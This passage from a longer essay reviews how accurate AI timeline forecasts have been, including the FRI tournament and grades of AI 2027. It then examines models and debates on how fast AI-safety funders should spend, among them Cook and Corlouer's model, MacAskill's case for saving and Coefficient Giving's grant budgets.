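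The comparison with non-experts turned out to be a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to how Armstrong and Sotala had built and interpreted a spreadsheet, and they agreed with her. Sotala (2016), in a post of the same title, explained that a misunderstanding about what his data codes meant had led to the false conclusion. Grace could find the error only because the two had published their data. That July, Muehlhauser removed a phrase about experts and novices from a passage quoted in his timelines review for Open Philanthropy, presumably because of Grace's correction. The correction removes the evidence that experts predict no better than anyone else, but it does not show that they predict well.

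The clustering around 20 years needs a separate test, but the sample is poorly suited to one. Muehlhauser sorted a similar collection of 65 predictions by who had made them. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that one person, Alexander Kruel, conducted in 2011 and 2012. These three sources account for about 70% of the predictions, so a pattern in the data may reflect the habits of a few social circles more than those of AI researchers over half a century.

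Survey results fit poorly with the saying that human-level AI is always twenty years away. In 1972, nearly three-quarters of respondents thought it was more than 20 years away. AI Impacts' surveys put a 50% chance of AI that can do every task at 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in late 2024. If researchers were simply repeating "twenty years", their forecasts would have stayed near that number. The weaker claim that people who have no idea when AI will arrive choose a date 10 to 50 years away fits much better, but that range includes almost any forecast a funder would consider acting on.

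Giving the same distance year after year is not necessarily irrational either. Suppose that AI has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of arriving in any year if it has not arrived already. With a hazard rate of 3.4% a year, the median wait is always 20 years, however long people have already waited. The chance of going 60 years without success is then

(1 − 0.034)^60 ≈ 1/8

Suppose someone said in 1959 that advanced AI had an even chance of arriving within twenty years, and kept giving the same forecast until 2019. On their view, there was a one in eight chance that it wouldn't arrive in those sixty years. Its failure to arrive counts against the view, but not by much, and is a weak reason to add decades to a forecast based on recent evidence.

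### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most thorough attempt to score people who also forecast AGI is FRI's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters debated with specialists in AI, biological risks, nuclear weapons and other threats. Participants first forecast alone, then revised their forecasts in teams over four stages. FRI rewarded accuracy and paid prizes for written arguments that helped others forecast better. For questions that won't be answered for decades, it paid participants for predicting what the others would say. This encouraged them to think hard, but it rewarded agreement with the group even when the group was wrong.

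In FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Their debate changed few minds, which one participant who commented on the announcement blamed on the format, since typed comments seemed too slow for such complex questions. Another participant recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the details by the time it came. One reader noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusual.

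Hadshar reports the tournament's forecasts for an "advanced AI" that could pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems and learn an Atari game quickly. The superforecasters' median date was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. The AI specialists' median was 2046, but only nine of them answered. Metaculus had a median of 2040, 20 years earlier than the superforecasters', even though its version of the test was harder.

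Their longer-range answers were also inconsistent. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so before 2100. Any year before 2070 is also before 2100, so the second probability cannot be lower than the first.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress.

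| Outcome | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

A standard way to score such forecasts is the Brier score:

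Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). AI reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025, so the superforecasters scored (0.023 − 1)², or 0.95. Someone who had no idea and said 50% would have scored 0.25.

One bad score may be bad luck, since events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 times. Luck is a less convincing explanation for all four outcomes. If the outcomes were independent, the probability of all four happening would be about 65 times as high under the specialists' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But all four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

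Both groups overestimated progress on climate technology, so they were not simply cautious about new technology. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as machines actually removed. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The typical individual did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The group median was much more accurate than most individuals, but it did not clearly beat the rule either. This agrees with a 2012 review of old technology forecasts, which, according to Muehlhauser, found that quantitative trends usually predict better than expert judgment. The comparison somewhat favored the rule, because many questions concerned things that change slowly or rarely happen.

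### Can forecasters learn from being surprised?

The Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt had begun a similar test a year earlier, when he commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on MATH and MMLU each June until 2025. The forecasters expected a score of 12.7% on MATH for June 2022, but the result was 50.3%. Steinhardt had also underestimated progress, so he published his own forecasts for the next year, along with his reasons.

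*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the new results fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, both close to the middle. Metaculus did slightly better. On Hypermind, the platform he had originally used, the MMLU score was again far outside the predicted range. The tournament's superforecasters had also been slow to adjust. In their first round, they gave only a 5% chance that the MATH record would be above 55% in 2024, but it had already reached 69.6% by June 2023.

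Two questions are too few to prove that Steinhardt had become a better forecaster, and his reasoning was less accurate than his forecasts. For instance, he had forgotten that newer models would be trained on more data. The result also depended on the rules, which excluded a model that could run its own code because the test did not allow calculators. A paper that August reported that this model scored 84.3% on MATH.

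Other checks give a more favourable picture than the tournament. Metaculus analysed all the AI forecasts on its own site and found that its combined predictions clearly beat naive guesses. Levermore (2023) scored the milestones in AI Impacts' 2016 survey and thought the researchers surveyed had been broadly right about which areas would advance fastest. AI had moved faster than they expected in writing and coding, but more slowly in games and robotics.

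FRI's newer panel gave 2030 as the date for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks. It is too early to score that forecast, but the panel may be underestimating the pace of progress, as the tournament did, because Claude Mythos Preview is only about one doubling in task length short of eight hours.

### Grading AI 2027

Detailed scenarios have tended to err the other way, with faster progress than actually occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario *AI 2027*. At that rate, changes that take 12 months in the scenario would have taken about 18. By July 2026, the two had raised their estimate to about 75%.

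If progress continued at a steady 65% of the scenario's pace, an event that the scenario puts in April 2027 would happen in about May 2028. At 75%, it would happen in about December 2027. These delays are short compared with the gap between the AI Futures Project's forecasts and those of FRI's experts. A forecaster who was wrong about the pace by a third could still be much closer to the right date than one who expected AGI in 2050.

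The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario and decided how to combine quite different measures into one figure. Some of those measures rest on weak data, and the data on uplift may be the weakest. The AI Futures Project told a reader that its uplift estimate for early 2025 had been too high, because it was written before METR published a study in which AI slowed programmers down. It now thinks that uplift reached that level only in late 2025. The reader had pointed out that most other evidence is self-reported, and that reports for one Anthropic model ranged from a 30% speed-up to 700%. Someone who interpreted those reports differently could arrive at a noticeably different grade.

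The authors deserve credit for making predictions specific enough to be proved wrong and then publishing an unflattering result. They had not expected events to keep pace with the scenario, which was faster than their median forecasts, so some shortfall was likely.

Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, written in 2021, did better. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* described it as a somewhat garbled but reasonable history of the following four years. The blog's author helped write *AI 2027*, so this is not an independent verdict either. There is also a selection effect, since people remember the scenario that came true and forget others written that year.

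The forecasts in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, have a mixed record so far. He argued that secret algorithms would give American companies a lasting lead. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* rates that claim wrong because Chinese models were only three to six months behind. It also finds that AI revenue was well below what he projected, and it leaves open his central claim of AGI by 2027.

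### From near-term errors to the date of AGI

A funder might correct for these errors by moving a panel's date earlier and a scenario's date later. Cotra's 2020 model, whose growth rates also proved too slow, further supports moving the panels' dates earlier. But the size of the correction is unknown. A superforecaster who underestimated AI's mathematics score may also have believed that such scores reveal little about whether AI can do most jobs. The Olympiad result shows that the score forecast was wrong, but it doesn't test the belief about jobs.

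Accuracy on near-term questions has also not helped identify whose long-term views to trust. In the tournament, FRI found almost no correlation between a person's short-run accuracy and their estimates of risk by 2100. One reason may be that people who disagreed about the distant future largely agreed about the near one, so near-term results could not show which of them was right about the long run. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that those most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

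More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI specialists 9%. A "yes" would favour the specialists by nine to one, more than any of the four AI results above, but a "no" would favour the superforecasters only slightly, because both groups thought it very likely. If the AI Futures Project's current dates are right, either answer will come too late to help a funder decide whom to believe.

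## How fast should a funder spend, given a timeline?

A funder who cannot tell whose timeline to believe still has to decide how much to give away this year. Money that it keeps earns a return and can pay for more work later, but may come too late if AGI arrives first. The simplest model of this choice has two inputs: *r*, the yearly return on savings, and *h*, the yearly hazard rate of AGI. If money cannot help once AGI exists, a dollar kept for a year is worth, on average,

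(1 + *r*)(1 − *h*)

times as much as a dollar spent now. The funder should save if this is above 1 and spend if it is below 1. The break-even hazard rate is *r*/(1 + *r*). With a return of 7%, that is 6.5% a year, which implies a median of about ten years if the rate stays constant. With a return of 20%, it is 16.7%, a median of about four years. In each case, the break-even median is exactly the time in which the savings double, so the model reduces to a simple rule: save only if the money will double before the median date.

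The two groups of forecasters who disagree by 22 years would therefore give a funder opposite advice. FRI's median expert gives AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039. That is a hazard rate of less than 2% a year, so savings that earn more than that should stay invested. The AI Futures Project gives AGI an even chance of arriving by around the end of 2027, which favors spending soon, because savings would have to double by then to offset the risk that AGI comes first, and no ordinary investment grows that quickly.

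### Adding diminishing returns

This model leaves out a lot, most importantly diminishing returns. It assumes the hundredth grant of the year is as good as the first, so the best choice is always to spend everything or nothing. In practice, funders support the best projects first and each further dollar achieves less, which is a reason to spread spending over several years.

Suppose that spending *x* in a year produces *x*^0.3 units of useful work. Doubling the year's budget then produces only 23% more work. The best plan makes the last dollar spent this year do as much expected good as the same dollar saved for next year, which gives

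next year's spending ÷ this year's spending = [(1 + *r*)(1 − *h*)]^(1/0.7)

Call this ratio *q*. If the money has to last indefinitely, the share of capital to spend each year is 1 − *q*/(1 + *r*).

| Hazard rate of AGI | Median wait | Share to spend each year at a 7% return | Share to spend each year at a 20% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 1.4% | Nothing yet |
| 6.5% | 10 years | 6.5% | 1.8% |
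| 10% | 6.6 years | 11% | 7% |
| 20% | 3.1 years | 25% | 21% |
| 30% | 1.9 years | 38% | 35% |
| 50% | 1 year | 62% | 60% |

Even a funder who expects AGI within two years should keep more than half of its money for later, because spending it all at once would waste much of it. The return on savings matters a lot when AGI is probably far off but very little when it is probably close. At the break-even hazard rate, the best plan is to spend only the interest.

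### Dickens's model

Michael Dickens built a more detailed model in 2021 to test whether the intuition that short timelines call for fast spending survives the mathematics. In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, a group of donors decides once a decade how much of its capital to spend on safety research. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive or how much research it will take to make it safe. If the donors have paid for enough by then, humanity survives and they can spend what is left on other good things. If not, everyone dies. They choose the schedule that maximises the sum, over all decades, of

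P(AGI arrives in that decade) × P(research so far is enough) × log(money left)

The last term sets this apart from the simpler models, because money still has a use after AGI.

| Median wait for AGI | Best spending schedule |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% a year for the first decade, then 1% to 2% |
| About 30 years (2050) | A peak of 3% a year within a few decades of the median date |
| 100 years | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

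Spending falls after the median date because Dickens used a log-normal distribution for the timeline. This distribution has a long tail, so the longer donors have waited for AGI, the longer they should expect to keep waiting.

The rates are low partly because the model assumes unspent money keeps its value. An earlier version assumed it would be worth nothing, and the best schedule spent a much larger share of the budget each decade, sometimes all of it. Dickens thought that version made the answer too easy, since donors who can spend on only one thing will obviously spend a lot on it. Whether money is worth anything after AGI therefore affects the spending rate at least as much as the timeline does, and it became the main point of dispute in 2026.

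Dickens calls this a toy model, and it assumes that donors can turn any amount of money into research instantly. One reader thought that people were scarcer than money and asked how the model would apply to labour. Dickens tried it with invented inputs in which the field has 1% of the labour it needs, recruitment makes its workforce grow 20% a year, and the median date for AGI is 2050. The best plan was to do nothing except recruit until 2050, which leaves an even chance that AGI arrives before the field has done any safety research. This plan still came out best because so small a field would probably have failed anyway.

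### Research, influence and the chance of success

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled what the money buys in more detail. They imagine one funder in control of all the money that the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do the most good they can with their resources, has set aside for AI risk. Each year, the funder can spend on research, which covers technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models, or on influence over the companies and governments that will decide how AGI is built. Write *M* for money, *R* for the stock of research and *I* for the stock of influence, with *x* and *y* for yearly spending on each. The three stocks change at these rates:

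change in *M* = *rM* − *x* − *y*

change in *R* = *x*^*a* × *R*^*m* − *uR*

change in *I* = *c* × *y*^*b* × *I*^*n* − *vI*

The exponents *a* and *b* set how quickly returns to spending diminish. If *m* or *n* is above zero, a larger stock makes the next unit cheaper, for instance because a trusted organisation can gain more trust more easily. Both stocks decay, at rates *u* and *v*, as research goes out of date and the companies where the funder has contacts lose their lead. Influence has an extra factor, *c*, because more people compete for it every year. Cook and Corlouer guessed that a dollar in 2022 bought 60% as much influence as in 2015 and would eventually buy only 2% as much.

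| Input | Best guess | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Money at the start | $4 billion | $1 billion to $15 billion |
| Yearly return, at first | 20% | 5% to 40% |
| Yearly return, eventually | 8.5% | 3% to 15% |
| Exponent on research spending, *a* | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| Exponent on influence spending, *b* | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Decay of research, *u* | 3% a year | 1% to 20% |
| Decay of influence, *v* | 25% a year | 15% to 300% |

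The initial return is so high because it includes new donors joining the movement as well as investment gains.

Research and influence combine into a single measure of preparedness, *S*:

*S* = [*wR*^*ρ* + (1 − *w*)*I*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

Here *w* is the importance of research relative to influence, and *ρ* sets how well one can replace the other. At *ρ* = 1 they are perfect substitutes. When *ρ* is very negative, preparedness depends almost entirely on whichever is scarcer, so safety research achieves nothing if no AI company will use it. Cook and Corlouer set *ρ* to 0.3.

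The chance that AGI goes well if it arrives at a given moment is an S-shaped function of preparedness:

*Q* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*l*(*S* − *S*₀)))

*S*₀ is the level of preparedness that gives an even chance of success, and *l* sets how steep the curve is around it. A bit more preparation helps a lot when a funder is near *S*₀, but little when it is far below or far above. This is the largest difference from the simple model with diminishing returns, where the first dollars always do the most good.

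The funder then chooses *x* and *y* for every year to maximise

*U* = ∫ *Q*(*t*) × *p*(*t*) × *e*^(−*dt*) d*t*

where *p*(*t*) is the AI timeline and *d* is a discount rate of 2% a year, mainly for other catastrophes that would make the work useless. *U* is therefore close to the overall probability that AGI goes well. To find the best schedule, Cook and Corlouer used optimal control theory, which assigns a value to one more unit of money, research or influence at each moment. Along the best path, the last dollar is worth the same whether the funder spends it on research, spends it on influence or saves it.

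The model can also include a warning shortly before AGI arrives, which Cook and Corlouer call a fire alarm. The funder learns the exact date and spends part of its remaining money at a constant rate until then. Whatever that buys counts toward the stocks *R* and *I* in the preparedness formula. They guessed that the warning would come six months ahead and that the funder could use only 10% of its money in that time. They also expected poor returns, with an exponent of 0.05 for research, so doubling the emergency budget would produce less than 4% more research. The main results assume no warning.

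### From 5% to 35% a year

Cook and Corlouer solved the model for three median dates and three levels of difficulty. Each cell of the table gives the average share of capital to spend each year from 2022 to 2030, then how much higher *U* is than if the funder spent 4% a year indefinitely.

| Chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022 | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
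| 25% (easy) | 25%, gain of 38% | 18%, gain of 18% | 15%, gain of 12% |
| 10% (medium) | 30%, gain of 39% | 12%, gain of 15% | 10%, gain of 12% |
| 4% (hard) | 35%, gain of 12% | 8%, gain of 6% | 5% to 6.5%, gain of 2% |

In the table, a harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is probably close, because the funder has only a few years to reach the steep part of the curve. If AGI is probably decades away, it calls for saving, because the funder can get there later with more money. The gains are relative, so a 12% gain might mean raising the chance of success from 10% to 11.2%. In the hard case with a median of 2050, the funder loses almost nothing by spending at the wrong rate.

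Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3% of their capital a year at the time. That estimate depends on how much of the capital was meant for AI. Open Philanthropy had about $17.8 billion and spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021. Cook and Corlouer assumed that at least a sixth of the $17.8 billion was for AI, which gives a rate of just under 3%. If the true share had been a twentieth, the rate would have been 9%, well within their recommended range.

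They later reran the model with probability distributions for nearly all the inputs, to find a schedule that does reasonably well across the range of possible values. The best constant rate was 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan was about 8% until then and 6% afterwards. These rates are far below 35%. They are based on few random samples, but are probably a better guide for a funder who is unsure of its timeline. The rates of 25% and above apply only to a funder who is confident that the median is around 2030.

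The shortest timeline tested had a median of 2030, which was then eight years away. A funder who now accepts the AI Futures Project's dates can learn from the results only whether to spend faster or slower, not by how much.

### What moves the answer

A higher discount rate, slower diminishing returns and a larger starting sum all favour faster spending. With ten times the money, the funder can go straight to the steep part of the curve, and *U* rises from 0.32 to 0.67. With a tenth of the money, it should save at first, and *U* falls to 0.09. Slower growth in capital favours slower spending, though still faster than the 2022 rate.

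Two of the results are puzzling. The best spending rate rises if research becomes cheaper as it accumulates, because early work makes later work more productive, but it also rises if research becomes more expensive. Cook and Corlouer found the second result surprising and left it for later work. They also found that a warning before AGI favours spending more beforehand, although one might expect the funder to save for the emergency. Yet when they added the uncertain inputs, they guessed that leaving out the warning would raise the best spending rate. Until someone explains this conflict, this part of the model is not a sound basis for decisions.

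A six-month warning of AGI, during which the funder can spend 10% of its money, raises *U* by 36%. A one-year warning, during which it can spend 20%, raises *U* by 56%. These gains are about as large as those from choosing the right spending schedule, so a funder may benefit as much from being able to recognise that AGI is close and having a plan for what to do next.

Cook and Corlouer consider the treatment of outside research the model's greatest weakness, especially for long timelines. Universities and companies also work on AI safety, and if they do enough of it, the funder's schedule hardly matters. The funder in the model cannot delay AGI, so the model excludes grants meant to slow AI down. It also keeps returns to spending constant over time, although a real funder can improve them by helping new organisations start. The solver does not always find the best schedule.

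The model's inputs, about 40 in all, are a more serious problem. Cook estimated them and admits he spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". He and Corlouer urge readers to enter their own. The model is useful for showing which beliefs call for fast spending, but its percentages are no more reliable than Cook's guesses.

In October 2022, Cook and Corlouer guessed that the movement's total wealth was $32.3 billion, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. The exchange collapsed a month later, and the guess no longer held. A funder that expects its capital to grow 20% a year should also allow for the chance that half of it disappears. The main model leaves out this risk, though the later version lets capital fall. Concentrated holdings are a reason to spend sooner, or at least to diversify.

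### Saving for the intelligence explosion

In 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill drew almost the opposite conclusion from short timelines. In *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast conversation about unfinished research from Forethought, the research organisation where they both work, he and Tom Davidson discuss whether donors should keep most of their money for the intelligence explosion. This is the period when AI doing AI research makes progress extremely fast.

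MacAskill's case depends on changing both inputs of the one-line model. He thinks a donor who takes transformative AI seriously should expect investments to grow 10-fold to 100-fold, because markets do not seem to have priced it in. He also thinks money can still be useful after AGI, so the relevant hazard is the chance that money loses its use, through extinction for instance, which may be much lower than the chance that AGI arrives. If savings will grow tenfold, saving is better unless the chance that the money will be worthless by then is more than 90%.

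MacAskill also expects each dollar to buy more during the explosion. Charities struggle to grow today because they cannot hire good people fast enough, but AI that could replace human workers would remove that limit. Donors could direct AI researchers to neglected work such as biodefence, information security and AI interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models). Prices would shift as intellectual work became cheap, and a donor who adapted faster than large institutions might find extraordinary bargains. He considers the argument much weaker for small donors, presumably because their giving is too small to exhaust today's best opportunities.

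Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, replied on behalf of Manifund, which runs a grantmaking programme. She reports that MacAskill suggested in a draft that a large donor might give 5% of its current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund's figure is 30% to 50%. Over the roughly three and a half years from August 2026, ignoring investment returns, MacAskill's figure works out to about 1.5% a year and Manifund's to 10% to 18%. MacAskill's rate is lower than the one Cook and Corlouer criticised in 2022, while Manifund's is in the middle of their range.

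Carol N's main objection to waiting is that other donors' money will grow too. Many people who own shares in Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give but cannot yet sell. In her example, a donor with $1 billion could provide half of all philanthropic funding this year. If the donor waits until the $1 billion becomes $10 billion, the $100 billion a year that other AI shareholders have waiting will also have grown tenfold, to $1 trillion. The donor's share would fall from 50% to 1%. She assumes that impact is proportional to share.

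That assumption implies fairly severe diminishing returns. Under it, savings that grow tenfold do more good later only if total funding grows less than tenfold. With an exponent of 0.3, as in Cook and Corlouer's model, the limit on total funding growth rises to about 27-fold. In Carol N's example total funding grows 500-fold, so saving does much less good than spending now under either assumption.

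Her $100 billion may be too high. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, puts the assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors at perhaps $400 billion. Spending 10% of that annually would provide $40 billion a year, or $400 billion a year if AI shares grew tenfold. If a tenth of the larger amount went to the causes the saver cares about, their funding would grow 20-fold from her starting point of $2 billion. Saving would then be the better choice with the exponent of 0.3, but not under her rule. The dispute depends heavily on how much of the new money goes to the same causes, which nobody knows.

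In a debate with Berger, the political theorist Rob Reich doubted that the new donors would spend close to 10% a year. He said that even in earlier waves of philanthropy, rich people gave away only about 1% to 1.5% a year. Private foundations have to pay out only 5%, and there is no minimum for donor-advised funds, which give donors their tax deduction before any charity receives the money. At 1.5%, Berger's $400 billion would yield only $6 billion a year, and a funder that saved its money would face far less competition. But Reich thought that donors who believe AGI is about ten years away have a strong reason to spend faster, because fewer causes would need them in a world of abundance.

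### Would money still matter?

In a 2025 discussion, *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (ScienceMon, 2025), Cook rejected the idea of saving for the period after AGI. He thinks AGI will most likely lead to humans losing control or going extinct, and that even a good outcome would probably be so strange that private wealth might have no clear role. Caleb Maresca argued in the same discussion that capital could become more important. If AI replaced nearly all workers, people could no longer get rich from wages, and billions without savings might need help.

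Jackson Wagner, another participant, expected a transition in which AI is about as capable as people but people can still influence what happens. Donors would have more money by then and a clearer view of what to do, but so would everyone else. This is close to the period that MacAskill wants to save for, and the case for saving depends on that period lasting long enough for donors to act.

Carol N raises a related objection that a donor who waits until AI can run a foundation, and then gives it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment, has more or less let AI take over. She would rather spend while people still have power. TheZvi, quoted in a comment on her reply, argues that by the time MacAskill wants to spend, people will either have already lost or be winning with plenty of money available, and that investing in AI in the meantime speeds up the danger.

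Carol N thinks part of this disagreement is about values. She says MacAskill believes that the futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in quality, so steering towards the best of them is worth more than preventing extinction. A donor who agrees has less reason to hurry, since ways to influence the long-term outcome may become clearer during the intelligence explosion. But for a donor whose priority is preventing an AI takeover, money that arrives after the dangerous systems exist is much less useful, however much it has grown through investment.

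The two sides agree on more than you would expect from their percentages. MacAskill would fund today's best opportunities, which he puts at perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. He also says the best use of money may often be to spend it now on things that let donors give more, and more effectively, when the explosion comes. Carol N replies that ordinary grants already do this, because new organisations need years to work out what to do and earn trust, and funders need practice at giving away large sums. MacAskill worries that his argument fails if expanding philanthropy requires real-world learning that AI cannot speed up. At least some of the work, such as building trust with governments, probably does require it, which is a good reason for even a committed saver to spend well above 1.5% a year.

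### What Coefficient Giving does

The largest funder in the field has chosen to spend faster. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people and organisations into the field) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

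Shorter timelines are one of Coefficient Giving's stated reasons for spending more. The other is that it expects a wave of new donors and wants organisations ready to use their money well. It argues that resources an organisation receives today are worth more than resources it receives in two years, because it needs time to hire and plan. A funder with a median timeline of 2045 could accept this argument, as long as it expected the new donors soon. Coefficient Giving is also giving considerably more this year to global health and farm animal welfare, where AI timelines matter much less. Its growth therefore does not show how much a change in timelines alone would have altered its budget. The head of its AI safety work also thinks most of that work is worth doing even if AI takes a long time.

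The totals are also hard to convert into a spending rate. If Coefficient Giving still had the roughly $3 billion for AI that Cook and Corlouer attributed to it in 2021, $1 billion a year would be about a third of that, at the top of their range. But its assets have changed since then, and a commitment can cover more than one year of spending. For example, the total includes more than $70 million for the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, which will last two years.

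Increasing commitments from $168 million to $1 billion in two years is a sixfold rise, but with an exponent of 0.3 it would buy only about 1.7 times as much research a year. Coefficient Giving reports that it keeps finding projects it is excited about, which suggests that returns are diminishing more slowly than that exponent implies. This is weak evidence, though, because the foundation is judging its own grants and few of the new ones have had time to produce results. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research led by Geoffrey Irving.

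Coefficient Giving says its main limit is staff time, which none of the models include. It has simplified approvals in response, so a typical grant needs active sign-off from only one person besides the grant-maker who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. Simplifying approvals lets each grant-maker handle more money but leaves less time to notice a bad grant. A funder that wants to be able to triple its spending when its timeline shortens has to recruit and train grant-makers beforehand.

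## Should a funder favour projects that pay off if AI arrives soon?

A year's budget can pay for a safety plan that an AI company could carry out next month, or for training a student who will first hold a senior job in the late 2030s. Choosing between them on dates alone would be a mistake, because a funder may be able to change much more in one scenario than in another. Leverage is the expected impact of a resource if a particular timeline turns out to be true, leaving aside how likely that timeline is. The weight a scenario deserves is the product of the two:

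weight = probability of the scenario × leverage within it

Suppose AGI has a 20% chance of arriving soon and an 80% chance of arriving later, and a dollar does five times as much good if AGI arrives soon. Multiplying each probability by the relative good a dollar does gives 0.2 × 5 = 1 for the early scenario and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the later one, so the funder should give slightly more attention to the early scenario even though it is less likely.

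The essay *Timelines to what?* works through a fuller example. It starts from Redwood Research chief scientist Ryan Greenblatt's rough estimate of when people will make the decisions that matter most for how AI turns out. It then assumes that work has three times as much leverage before 2029 as between 2029 and 2036, and a third as much after that.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share after weighting |
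|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033 to 2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Someone might use these figures to decide whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that would make them 40% more effective until 2036. On the unweighted shares, starting work immediately scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 and taking the degree first scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63, so the degree is slightly better. After weighting, the scores are 87 and about 60, so the degree is clearly worse.

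The leverage figures are crude. They come from answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 survey of Coefficient Giving's staff, and according to the essay, they may be totally wrong. But the degree is the worse choice even without a threefold difference, as long as work before 2029 has more than 1.2 times the leverage of work between 2029 and 2036.

### Why short timelines might offer more leverage

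The most common argument for favouring these projects is neglectedness. If AI arrives soon, few people will have had time to work on its risks, so each person's work matters more. Over a longer period, governments and philanthropists will probably notice the problem and put more money into it.

The near future is also easier to plan for. A funder today can name the companies most likely to build transformative AI, the techniques they use and the politicians who oversee them. Ord points out in *Broad Timelines* that large language models did not exist nine years earlier, so a detailed plan written now for 2035 may be about the wrong kind of AI.

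Short timelines may also be more dangerous. Suppose AI has a 25% chance of arriving soon, with a 40% risk of takeover if it does, and a 75% chance of arriving later, with a 10% risk. The early scenario then contributes 10 percentage points of takeover risk and the later one 7.5, so the early scenario accounts for more than half of the total risk even though it is less likely.

Extra preparation can help more in a lower-risk scenario than in a higher-risk one. On the S-shaped curve in Cook and Corlouer's model, a little more preparation raises the chance of success *Q* in proportion to *Q*(1 − *Q*), which is 0.25 when *Q* is 50% and 0.09 when *Q* is 10% or 90%. A funder who gives humanity a 50% chance of success if AI comes soon and 90% if it comes late should therefore favour the early scenario by a factor of 2.8. A funder who puts those chances at 10% and 50% should favour the late scenario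 by the same factor.

The last argument is that work for long timelines can wait. If AI arrives late, a funder can still do that work in a few years, but if AI arrives soon, only work done now will help. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, accepts this in general but notes that some work, such as building a movement, has to happen in sequence or grow over many years. A programme that takes ten years cannot start in 2030 and be ready for 2035. On balance, Delaney leans slightly towards prioritising the early scenarios, and suggests planning around the date by which one thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived.

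### Forethought's three scenarios

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Mia Taylor and MacAskill, replies that this case leaves out much of what improves with time. It compares scenarios in which companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies probably develops advanced AI first, and better software drives a fast takeoff. The world looks much as it does now, and people working on AI safety have plenty of money but little time to spend it well. In the 2035 scenario, China has a substantial chance of leading, and other companies or a government project may have overtaken today's front-runners. AI at the early 2026 level has had about a decade to spread through the economy. In the 2045 scenario, the United States and China are about equally likely to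 lead, and the safety field may be able to employ large numbers of human-level AI workers during the intelligence explosion.

Forethought expects takeoff to be slower in scenarios where AI arrives later. If each improvement in AI is harder to achieve, AI research takes longer to automate and progress afterwards is slower too. A slow takeoff gives people more warning and lets them use weaker AI systems they trust to monitor stronger ones. This supports the view that early arrival is riskier. However, current models learn from human writing, which may make them easier to align than AI built by some later method.

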